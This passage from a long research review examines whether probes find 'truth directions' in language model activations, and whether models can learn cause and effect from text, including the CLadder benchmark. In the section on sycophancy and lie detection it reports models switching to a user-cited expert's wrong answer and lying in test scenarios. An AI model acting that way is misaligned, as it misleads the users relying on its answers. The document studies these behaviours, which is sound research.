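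The method did much worse on models with the same basic design as today's chat models. Only GPT-J had that design, and the method scored 61.7% on it. Levinstein and Herrmann got between 50% and 57% on LLaMA 30B, even though the loss was very low. In the last layer, their probes gave an average of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.035 to statements with one. The probes were detecting the word "not", which almost minimizes the loss because exactly one statement in each pair contains it. The subtraction step should have prevented this, but it didn't.

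A better subtraction step might fix that problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann also have a logical objection. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ that a statement can have,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

If $P$ is "commonly believed", a direction that encodes "true and commonly believed" is as consistent as one that encodes "true", so consistency can't be used to distinguish them. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method implicitly assumes that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge, though it may be something else.

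### Directions that change a model's answers

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labels again, with simpler statements and a simpler probe. Their statements followed templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and several sets had a matching set of negations. They computed their direction, $\theta$, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, which is the usual method for steering.

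A probe trained in the standard way often classifies equally well but points in a different direction. If the activations also vary with an irrelevant feature whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, training tilts the probe away from that feature. This reduces errors but moves the probe off the truth direction, which matters if researchers want to use it for steering.

For the steering test, Marks and Tegmark gave Meta's LLaMA 2 models two labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary, then a third statement followed by "This statement is:". They recorded $D$, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Then they added $\theta$ to the activations at the end of a false statement and measured how much of the gap to a true statement this closed:

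$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

At 0 the steering has no effect, and at 1 the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. A reverse test subtracts $\theta$ from true statements.

| Statements behind the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
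|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Standard probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction built from statements about cities almost completely reversed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. But the direction in the bottom row was nearly as effective at making the model label false statements as true. That direction comes from text that states no facts, in which the last token was either the most likely one or the 100th most likely. It should have little to do with truth, which makes the cities result harder to interpret.

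Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and the probability of the text are strongly correlated (0.95) in the vocabulary statements. When statements are negated, likely text is often false. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, and the correlation for negated vocabulary statements is −0.89. On sets like these, probes trained on likely text did worse than chance. Truth probes did better on negated vocabulary statements when negated city statements were added to their training data. So the steering results alone can't show whether the direction represents truth or plausibility, but the classification results support truth.

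The steering results also come from a model asked to label a statement, so they don't show that it uses the same direction when it writes its own answer.

### Why "not" reversed the probes

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers an explanation for the negation failures. It found that true and false statements separate along two directions. The general direction, $t_G$, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity direction, $t_P$, points from false to true for affirmative statements and the opposite way for negated ones. The direction from false to true is therefore $t_G + t_P$ for affirmative statements and $t_G - t_P$ for negated ones.

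For example, suppose the general direction $t_G$ has length 1, the polarity direction $t_P$ has length 1.5, and the two are at right angles. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $t_G + t_P$, so its score is the position along the general direction plus 1.5 times the position along the polarity direction.

| Statement | Along general direction | Along polarity direction | Score |
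|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1.5 | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The probe gets both negated statements wrong. A probe that reads only the general direction gets all four right.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports measurements close to these made-up numbers for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The affirmative and negated truth directions were about 115° apart, compared with 113° in the example. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually scored false statements above true ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

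Bürger and colleagues used their account to build a lie detector, which they trained on simple affirmative and negated statements and tested on 52 scenarios in which the model itself lied after reading some context. A summary of *Truth is Universal* puts the detector's accuracy at 95%, compared with 79% for a standard probe and 73% for contrast-consistent search. Bürger and colleagues gave 93.8% in a conference talk. They can't rule out that the general truth direction is a combination of simpler features, in which case it could fail on new kinds of text.

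The two directions may be a temporary stage in the model's computation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked them through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities sorted their negations almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 and correctly in later layers. The early layers seem to encode that Paris and France go together, before the model applies "not".

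That can't fully explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, because they used late layers. The choice of model may explain the rest. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six subjects with Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six with the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models don't represent truth consistently, and that simple probes are good enough when a model does. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so their results show that the reversal disappears in stronger models, but not that the probes become reliable.

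### Five kinds of truth, and answers given to please

Negation changes a sentence but not its subject matter or the reason for saying it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied both. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
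- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, in which the model's reply says whether a described action is wrong

In the post-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. They also worked well on the other kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

Ying and colleagues then tested sycophantic answers, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions. Then they asked again, adding an invented biography, such as that of a physics professor at Stanford, and a sentence giving the answer this expert believed was right. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. Ying and colleagues matched each switch with a case in which the same expert favoured the model's original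 answer and the model kept it. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth could barely distinguish the switched answers from the kept ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

The activations still contained the information. A probe trained on sycophantic answers detected new ones with an AUROC above 0.95, and a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the specialised probes. Ying and colleagues therefore propose that a model has many truth directions, ranging from general to narrow, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement captures a mixture of them. To separate these directions, they trained a probe on all the datasets, erased its direction from the activations, and repeated the process several times. The first general direction correctly classified between 85% of cases (for logical statements) and 100% (for a scenario about insider trading). After removing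 the general directions, they found others that each worked for one kind of statement and performed close to chance on the rest.

Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. This change might partly explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models, though nobody has tested whether it causes the behaviour. The effect is less robust in the Qwen models, where it appeared only when the researchers held the probe's weights closer to zero.

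Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions, paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering Llama 3.1 8B changed the ratio of their probabilities. Narrow directions shifted the ratio towards the right answer by about 5% on average, but the general direction surprisingly shifted it towards the wrong answer by about 7%. Both effects are very small, and the researchers found that steering mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured. The general direction may have favoured wrong answers because it was derived partly from sycophantic answers, since the sycophancy direction alone favoured them even more.

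Marks and Tegmark had found far larger effects, but they asked the model to label a statement, while Ying and colleagues measured which answer the model itself would give.

### Facts a model recalls and answers it has to compute

Poulis and colleagues tested whether probes for truth still work on statements that combine several facts the model knows, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on single cities worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but it did much worse when the statement required counting through a list of five or six. Training on a two-city version of the counting task hardly helped, giving an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on those longer lists reached 0.82, so the model's internal states contained some information about the answer, but in a different form from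 the one the other probes had learned.

Arithmetic showed a similar limit. In later layers, the internal states for right and wrong equations separated when the equations had one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52". They became increasingly mixed with two or three operations, and a probe trained on two-operation equations stayed below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could judge these statements correctly when asked. If a model can't work out whether "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" is true by the time it processes the full stop, its activations at that point don't contain the answer for a probe to find. Current assistants usually write out the steps of such a problem, and the activations after those steps may well contain the answer. The tests also used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The harder statements were longer, and the length itself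 may have made probing harder.

An ordinary probe classifies every statement as either true or false and has no output for cases where there is no verdict. Poulis and colleagues write that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad challenged this two-way set-up in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) and proposed probes that sort statements into more than two classes. Such probes can allow for statements that are neither true nor false. They could also help with statements like Levinstein and Herrmann's "France is hexagonal", whose truth depends on how precise the speaker means to be.

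Difficulty may also explain part of the result on sycophancy. The questions in that test came from subjects such as college physics and abstract algebra, and many required calculation, while the probes were trained on simple statements. However, the base models' AUROC of 0.74 suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

### Could the probes be detecting the wording?

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes pick up only cues in the words, with no contribution from what the model has learned. They ran the same sentences through Llama 3.1 8B with random parameters. Probes on the resulting activations had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas all of them reached 1.0 with the model's real parameters.

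Vicidomini controls for the last token by ending each sentence with a full stop. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" end in different words, so a probe on the final word could partly be detecting the word rather than whether the sentence is true. Without a full stop, the average AUROC was already 0.534 before the first layer had computed anything. With a full stop, both sentences end in the same token, and the AUROC starts at 0.5, which is chance level.

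So the wording alone doesn't explain the results. A model may still rely on learned associations between words, as the reversals under negation suggest, but in capable models the middle layers correct for the "not". Style is harder to rule out because Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements used by Ying and colleagues, including the false versions, and they acknowledge that this may have left stylistic cues.

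### Could they be detecting what the user expects?

In ordinary tests, the user expects true statements, so a probe could be detecting either truth or what the user expects. Ying and colleagues separated the two by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because this request calls for false statements, they labelled the true ones as lies. With those labels, a probe that detects literal truth should rank the statements almost perfectly backwards, while one that detects what the user expects should rank them correctly.

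Their sycophancy test also distinguishes the two readings. The model agrees with the user in both halves of each matched pair, so a probe that only detected agreement would do no better than chance.

| Test | AUROC if the probe detects truth | AUROC if it detects what the user expects | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | near 1 | near 1 | above 0.95 |
| Sycophantic answers | near 1 | near 0.5 | about 0.55 |
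| Statements by a "dishonest person" | near 0 | near 1 | about 0.55 |

Neither reading fits all three rows. A probe for expectations would produce the sycophancy result, but it should have done far better on the dishonest person. A probe trained on that test's inverted labels ranked ordinary statements backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.28, so the activations in the test do contain some information about literal truth. The probes probably respond to a mixture of truth and expectation. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Long and colleagues, in which probes followed the output a model had been instructed to give rather than the facts.

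The probe trained on all the datasets also did well in the dishonest-person case, which means it put false statements on the "honest" side whenever the prompt asked for them. The general direction is therefore closer to giving the answer the situation calls for than to literal truth. Such a probe could still be useful for catching lies, but it would be a poor way to check facts.

### Could they be detecting what people commonly say?

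The results on negation conflict with the idea that a truth direction only marks how likely a statement is as text. That idea is the crudest form of the most persistent reading, on which the direction only marks what most texts claim. The clearest evidence comes from a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on one-step sums, a subject on which popular opinion hardly exists. Its AUROC averaged 0.96 across statements about cities, their negations and their conjunctions. Because an AUROC can't exceed 1, it must have been at least 0.88 on each of the three. The probe therefore separated true negations from false ones well, even though the likeliest ending of a negated statement makes it false.

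A subtler version is still possible, in which the direction marks whatever well-informed texts agree on. Ying and colleagues' results on fictional statements fit this reading well. Probes trained on facts about the world also favoured "Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers" over a version with Tony Stark, although neither man exists and the first sentence is right only because the stories say so. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

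Separating truth from common opinion requires statements that people often get wrong. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Choosing the answer with the highest probability was right 29% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. Using a direction built from fifty labelled examples raised this to 72% to 81%. But a direction built from ordinary science questions didn't work on TruthfulQA, as one would expect if that direction followed common opinion.

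The directions for the two kinds of question were also nearly at right angles in two of the three models they compared. This adds little evidence that the directions are unrelated, because Ying and colleagues found that ordinary angles between directions are often close to 90° even when a probe trained on one dataset works well on the other.

The failed transfer has another possible explanation. Right answers to trick questions may share a style, such as denying what the question assumes, and fifty examples could be enough to learn that style. Ruling this out would require true and false answers written in the same style, on questions where the false answer is the popular one.

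## What text can teach about cause and effect

The claim that language models have no grasp of cause and effect has a better argument behind it than the claim about truth, because it rests on a theorem. According to the theorem, passive records almost never determine what would happen if someone intervened, and pretraining text is a passive record of what people wrote. The theorem is correct, but whether it limits a language model depends on what the text is about.

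### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define formally:

| Level | Activity | Question about a drug | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How many of the patients who take it recover? | $P(y \mid x)$ |
| Intervention | Doing | How many would recover if everyone took it? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ |
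| Counterfactual | Imagining | This patient took it and didn't recover. Would they have recovered without it? | $P(y_{x'} \mid x, y')$ |

The "do" means that someone sets the variable from outside, which overrides whatever normally determines it.

Suppose half of all patients with some illness have a severe form. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, with these recovery rates:

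| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 40% |
| Mild | 90% | 80% |

The drug adds ten percentage points in both groups. But of 1,000 patients, the 500 who take it include 400 severe and 100 mild cases, of whom 200 + 90 = 290 recover, or 58%. The 500 who don't take it include 100 severe and 400 mild cases, of whom 40 + 320 = 360 recover, or 72%. Anyone who only compares the two groups will conclude that the drug does harm. If all 1,000 took it, 250 + 450 = 700 would recover (70%), and if nobody did, 200 + 400 = 600 would (60%). The general formula, with $z$ for severity, is

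$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The observed rates weight the two groups by $P(z \mid x)$ instead, so they mix the drug's effect with the doctors' choice of patients.

This calculation assumes that the severity came first and the doctors responded to it, which the numbers don't show. Suppose instead that doctors handed out the drug by coin toss, and that "severe" described the patient a week later, after the drug had made most people worse. Every number above could be the same, but the drug would now be causing the severity. The rates under intervention would then be the observed ones, 58% and 72%, and the same records would support the opposite advice.

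A trial would distinguish these two cases, but it would not settle questions at the third level. Among the severe patients, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. The drug might save 10% of them and harm nobody. Or 50% might recover only with the drug, 40% only without it, and 10% never. The trial results would be the same either way. Yet for a severe patient who took the drug and didn't recover, the chance that they would have recovered without it is zero under the first possibility and 80% under the second.

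Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are the normal case. If someone picked a set of causal mechanisms at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that data from one level would settle every question at the next would be zero. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. They add that causal inference is still possible, because observations combined with an assumption, such as "severity came first", can be enough.

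### A trial report is an observation about an intervention

Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks as "beyond reach of associational learning systems". In *The Book of Why*, published the same year, he and the science writer Dana Mackenzie said that deep learning systems would never answer questions about interventions as long as they had only first-level data and no causal model.

A language model in pretraining has only first-level (observational) data, since it reads tokens without intervening on them. But the variables in that data are tokens, while the question is about drugs and recoveries. Reading the sentence "In the trial, 70% of patients assigned the drug recovered, against 60% of the others" is an observation, but the sentence describes the result of an intervention. A model can learn to predict that sentence, and to answer questions with it, by association alone. The theorem still holds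 for the tokens, so statistics about text don't determine how documents would change if someone replaced a word, but a user asking about the drug wants to know something else.

The philosopher Justin Tiehen makes the same point in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*. Causal facts may be unobservable, but the words "cause" and "would have" are as visible in a text as the word "red". So the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to fail at causal questions. Tiehen also offers Pearl's side the reply that such a model depends entirely on people who act, imagine and then write down what they found.

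It also depends on them for accuracy. Text about the drug may also include the 58% and 72% figures and an article that concludes from them that the drug is dangerous. As with other claims, nothing in the text reliably shows which to trust.

Pearl has since changed his mind about how far the theorem applies. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal information. The restrictions between the levels, he said, "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had tested ChatGPT on an example from the book, in which a captain signals two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. After some digressions and further prompting, ChatGPT answered that the prisoner would still be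 dead because the second rifleman's shot was enough, and it correctly called this overdetermination. Pearl gave the answer an A+.

Pearl kept one objection, that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own into which new knowledge can fit. He said that it would need prompting from scratch if given a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure as the firing squad problem. Unlike the theorem, this objection predicts how models will behave on new problems, so it can be tested. Pearl's only test was his own conversations with a 2023 system.

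He also placed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program learns what its moves lead to, but in his view it can't infer anything about a move it has never tried, or combine what it knows about two actions to predict the effect of doing both. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, so assistants have at least some data about the results of their own actions.

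### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that language models often answer causal questions correctly, but deny that this makes the models causal. For example, a scientist can work out that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places, while anyone can read the same fact on Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues say that learning it from measurements is arguably what we mean by understanding, and that reading the article doesn't provide this understanding.

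They make the idea precise with two models. One describes the world, for example altitude and temperature. The other, a "meta" model, describes facts about the first, so its observational data contain the answers to questions about the effect of changing altitude. Text comes from this second model. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly exactly when the correct answer minimises its training error, because the relevant fact appeared in the training text and correlated with the question. They say they can't prove this, because they would have to trace the causal facts in the training data and show that each was the answer that minimised the error.

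The argument combines two separate claims. One is that a model's causal knowledge comes from text that people wrote. That is true of a base model, but it is also true of most of what any person knows about medicine or history. Pearl himself compares models to teachers who can't experiment and who learned from other teachers, who learned from books, though he thinks people differ in having an innate causal template to update. Zečević and colleagues say that a system counts as causal for a given question if it can supply the right interventional fact, wherever the fact came from.

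The other claim, that models only recite, is what gives the parrot comparison its force. Some of the paper's own results count against it. Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-4 six questions about chains of cause and effect between invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and it answered all six correctly. Because these things are invented, GPT-4 could not have learned what they cause from its training text. Even if it recited the general rule that causes form chains, it had to apply that rule to a new case, which is most of what people mean by reasoning.

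### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A model that could only recite causal facts could not work out a causal link that nobody had described. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a system can learn how to find such links purely by imitation. The idea is that an expert who intervenes on every variable, and then acts on the results, demonstrates a strategy that works in any system with the same number of variables. A learner that copies those interventions on a new system will have the information it needs to act.

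One experiment used small systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links and strengths in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then chose the best intervention to raise a target variable. A neural network learned to predict the expert's actions without acting itself. In all of its training episodes, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test, the network had to run its own experiments on systems in which D was the strongest influence on E, and then raise E.

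The network earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy much more closely than they matched four simpler ones. Two of those relied on correlations, and two used rules of thumb, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value of E. The network couldn't have memorized the link from D to E, because the training data didn't contain it. In a version with ten variables, it learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for combinations it hadn't encountered before.

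Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training, on a game described in words. The objects in the game differ in colour, shape and texture. One of these properties secretly matters, and the player wins by picking the object that is unique in that property. Before choosing, the player can change an object's features and see whether picking it up brings a reward. The prompt contained four worked games in which the secret property was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the third property mattered, but only when the prompt included explanations and written-out reasoning. The researchers had selected the worked games for how well the model did with them on the two familiar properties, so the result shows what it could do with a very good prompt.

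These results are consistent with the hierarchy theorem because the learner, though passive, was trained on data that recorded interventions. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, experimental data don't become observational when we read them in a paper. The learner also had to intervene for itself at test time. An assistant can do this when it debugs a program by running code, but it can't run a trial when it answers a question about a drug from memory. The systems were also tiny, and the expert's demonstrations were far more orderly than text on the internet.

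### What robust behaviour would prove

A third approach is to work out what must be true of a system that copes well with change, regardless of how it learned. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of interventions on its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

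The drug example shows how the proof works. An agent betting at even odds on whether a patient will recover is told of a change. With probability $q$, every patient will now get the drug; otherwise, something will prevent recovery altogether. The chance of recovery is then 0.70$q$, so a perfect agent switches its bet from "no" to "yes" when $q$ passes 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. An agent that relies on the observed rate of 58% switches at 0.50/0.58, or 0.86, and bets wrongly for every $q$ in between. The switching point therefore shows whether the agent knows the drug's effect or only the correlation. With enough such mixtures, the proof recovers every causal link among the variables that affect the outcome, along with the probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, the recovered model is slightly wrong, and weak links may be missing.

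It is tempting to conclude that capable language models must have causal models. The theorem doesn't support that without further evidence, because its conditions are demanding:

- The agent must do well under interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to encode part of the causal model.
- The agent's decision must not affect the outcome it is betting on. Predicting the next token of an existing text fits this, but writing an answer that changes what the user does next doesn't. Richens and Everitt think this condition mainly simplifies the proof, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title extends the result to such cases.
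- The training data must contain enough information to identify the causal model. A reward for robustness can't supply information that isn't there.

The theorem does turn the dispute into a question about behaviour. A system with no causal model must fail under some interventions, so anyone who thinks language models lack one should be able to find those failures.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that pursue new goals in one environment. Their world model is a table of probabilities $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose that for every goal made of up to $n$ steps, an agent succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Then its choices alone determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability, with

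$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method estimates an outcome's probability by offering an agent a choice between two goals and noting which it pursues, since the choice shows which goal is more achievable. For an outcome with a probability of 0.7 and an agent at least 90% as successful as the best one, the estimate is within 0.10 of the truth when $n$ is 50 and within 0.03 when $n$ is 500. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

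By contrast, an agent that only ever pursues immediate goals doesn't need such a model, and its choices may give no information about the probabilities. A language model differs from the agents in this theorem, even though predicting one token at a time may seem like an immediate goal. Those agents output only actions, while a language model outputs probabilities for what comes next, so it is already a predictive model of text. It is still an open question how much it models the world behind the text.

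An assistant that completes long tasks with tools resembles the agents in this theorem more than a system that only makes predictions does. The theorem as stated still doesn't cover such an assistant, because it assumes a finite environment with fixed rules that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can observe only partly. Neither version shows that an agent uses the model its behaviour encodes. The result also implies less causal knowledge than the earlier theorem, because an agent can achieve any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, as long as it knows what its own actions lead to.

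### When predicting the next token favours causes

These theorems establish what a successful agent must have learned, but not whether next-token prediction teaches it. Two 2026 papers address that question with artificial data. In *Models with a Cause*, which has the more favourable result, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) proved that token order is enough for existing algorithms to recover a unique causal model of how each token depends on earlier ones, provided the sequences satisfy the standard assumptions of causal inference. Order helps because a later token can't cause an earlier one, which is the kind of assumption the drug records lacked. In the paper's experiments, transformers (the design behind current language models) learned the statistical properties needed to recover the causal model, though they got only the ranking of the probabilities right, not the exact values.

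That result concerns causes among tokens, but writers don't always report events in causal order. "The patient died because the dose was too high" puts the effect first. Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, studied what happens when effects can appear before their causes by training transformers on lists of variables and their values from a fixed network of 64 variables. A variable's direct causes determined its value, except that a random error reversed its sign a quarter of the time. Arpit tested whether a model would predict a variable from its direct causes alone.

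Ordinary next-token training failed this test in two ways. If effects sometimes came first in the training lists, the models used them as clues. Arpit proved that this is the best way to lower the training loss, since an effect carries information about whether the sign was reversed, but it makes the model worse at predicting what the causes alone would produce. If causes always came first in training, the models had not been trained on early effects, and their errors rose sharply when the test lists contained some. To come close to relying on direct causes, the models needed enough width, enough data, and lists in which effects never came first, in both training and use.

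It can be correct to use an effect as a clue to its cause. Someone who reads that a patient was given the drug should raise their estimate that the case was severe, and 58% is the right forecast for that patient. But it is the wrong answer to "What if we gave it to everyone?", and the pretraining loss rewards the forecast. A model can therefore learn the answer to that question from a trial report and still drift towards the forecast when a prompt is worded like ordinary records.

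To correct this, Arpit shows the models each list twice, once with the effects moved to the front, and trains them to give the same prediction both times. This brought the models much closer to relying on causes alone and also helped with school mathematics problems that contained distracting text. He counts a hint about the answer, such as a user's stated opinion, as an effect of the answer, because people who state an answer often know it. On this account, a model that agrees with a mistaken user is making a reasonable prediction from a clue that happens to be wrong.

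## Tests of causal reasoning and of internal world models

Researchers have used causal questions that can't be answered from memory to look for the failures that Richens and Everitt's theorem predicts in a system without a causal model. They have also looked inside small models trained on a world with known rules, such as a board game or a street map.

### Questions that memory can't answer

A model that says smoking causes cancer may have read so on thousands of pages. To test inference instead of recall, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) needs questions whose answers appear nowhere. CLadder, released in 2023, gets them from a program that picks a causal graph, adds invented probabilities and turns both into an English question with a yes-or-no answer. An item in its usual form, with made-up numbers, would be:

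> Smoking affects tar deposits, and tar deposits affect lung cancer. Nothing else plays a part. Of people who don't smoke, 20% get lung cancer. Of people who smoke, 35% do. Will smoking increase the chance of lung cancer?

The answer is yes. Other versions use nonsense words or give familiar things effects that contradict common sense, so a model that repeats what it has read about them will answer incorrectly. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels.

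Early models did badly on CLadder. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 62% and the first LLaMA 44%, when guessing would get about 50%. Scores are now far higher. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, got 94.7% right when it could reason before answering. It did about as well on CLadder's published questions with nonsense words (94.1% of 10,240) and on those that contradict common sense (95.2% of 10,392), so it isn't reciting facts about topics such as smoking. But Clarke and colleagues argue that it probably isn't reasoning about causes either.

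### How a generated benchmark can mislead

The program that generates CLadder's questions leaves patterns in them. Many questions about the overall effect of a treatment give two probabilities first, as in the example above. Checking which is larger, and whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", gives the right answer almost every time, even when five more probabilities follow. This rule would fail on the drug records described earlier, where fewer of the treated patients recover although the drug helps.

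To see how far such patterns go, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on only surface features of the questions: their length, a few of their numbers, and whether they contained phrases such as "more likely". It got 86.8% right. Language models also learn the patterns quickly. Four open models that scored between 52% and 64% all passed 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions and 94% after 16,000. The smallest had only 3 billion parameters. Copies of CLadder are widespread online, so commercial models may well have trained on it.

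Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions. Five leading models scored only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points lower without the causal graph and the background conditions. When some or all of the probabilities were deleted, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

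The last result is hard to reconcile with any kind of reasoning. The deletions are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the questions concern familiar things. A model that isn't told how smoking relates to cancer can supply the link itself, and can guess the answer without any numbers. In one type of question, the graph shows that neither variable influences the other, so the numbers never affect the answer and a good causal reasoner would ignore them too.

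The detailed scores also include a result that surface patterns don't easily explain, on 960 "deterministic counterfactuals". In these, fixed rules determine what would have happened, as in Pearl's firing squad. The last column is for CounterBench, a separate benchmark of 1,200 counterfactual questions about abstract variables.

| System | All CLadder questions | Deterministic counterfactuals | CounterBench |
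|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | 52.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5, answering directly | 81.4% | 70.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 94.7% | 94.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first | 93.5% | 93.4% | 52.1% |

On the deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest performs at about chance, while GPT-5.5 gets 94% right if it reasons first and 70% if it doesn't. GPT-5.5's training data is the same in both cases, so exposure to CLadder can't fully explain its results. GPT-5.5 might still benefit from subtler patterns that the random forest's features miss.

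Clarke and colleagues take the CounterBench scores as proof that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar problems. I am less ready to draw that conclusion, because the scores stay at chance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6, whether or not the model reasons first.

A random forest that fails on CLadder's counterfactuals is unlikely to be reasoning when it scores 79.1% on CounterBench's, which suggests that CounterBench has its own patterns that reveal the answers. The language models may also interpret the questions differently from the people who wrote the answer key.

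A score above 90% on CLadder is therefore poor evidence of causal reasoning, since a simple classifier that ignores causes gets 87%. Clarke and colleagues recommend always reporting such a classifier's score alongside the model's, or keeping the question generator secret.

### Changing the words

Yu and Zhou tested whether language models' answers depend on familiar words. In 1,500 CLadder questions about everyday things, they replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2 and changed nothing else. A system that works from the causal graph and the numbers should give the same answers to both versions.

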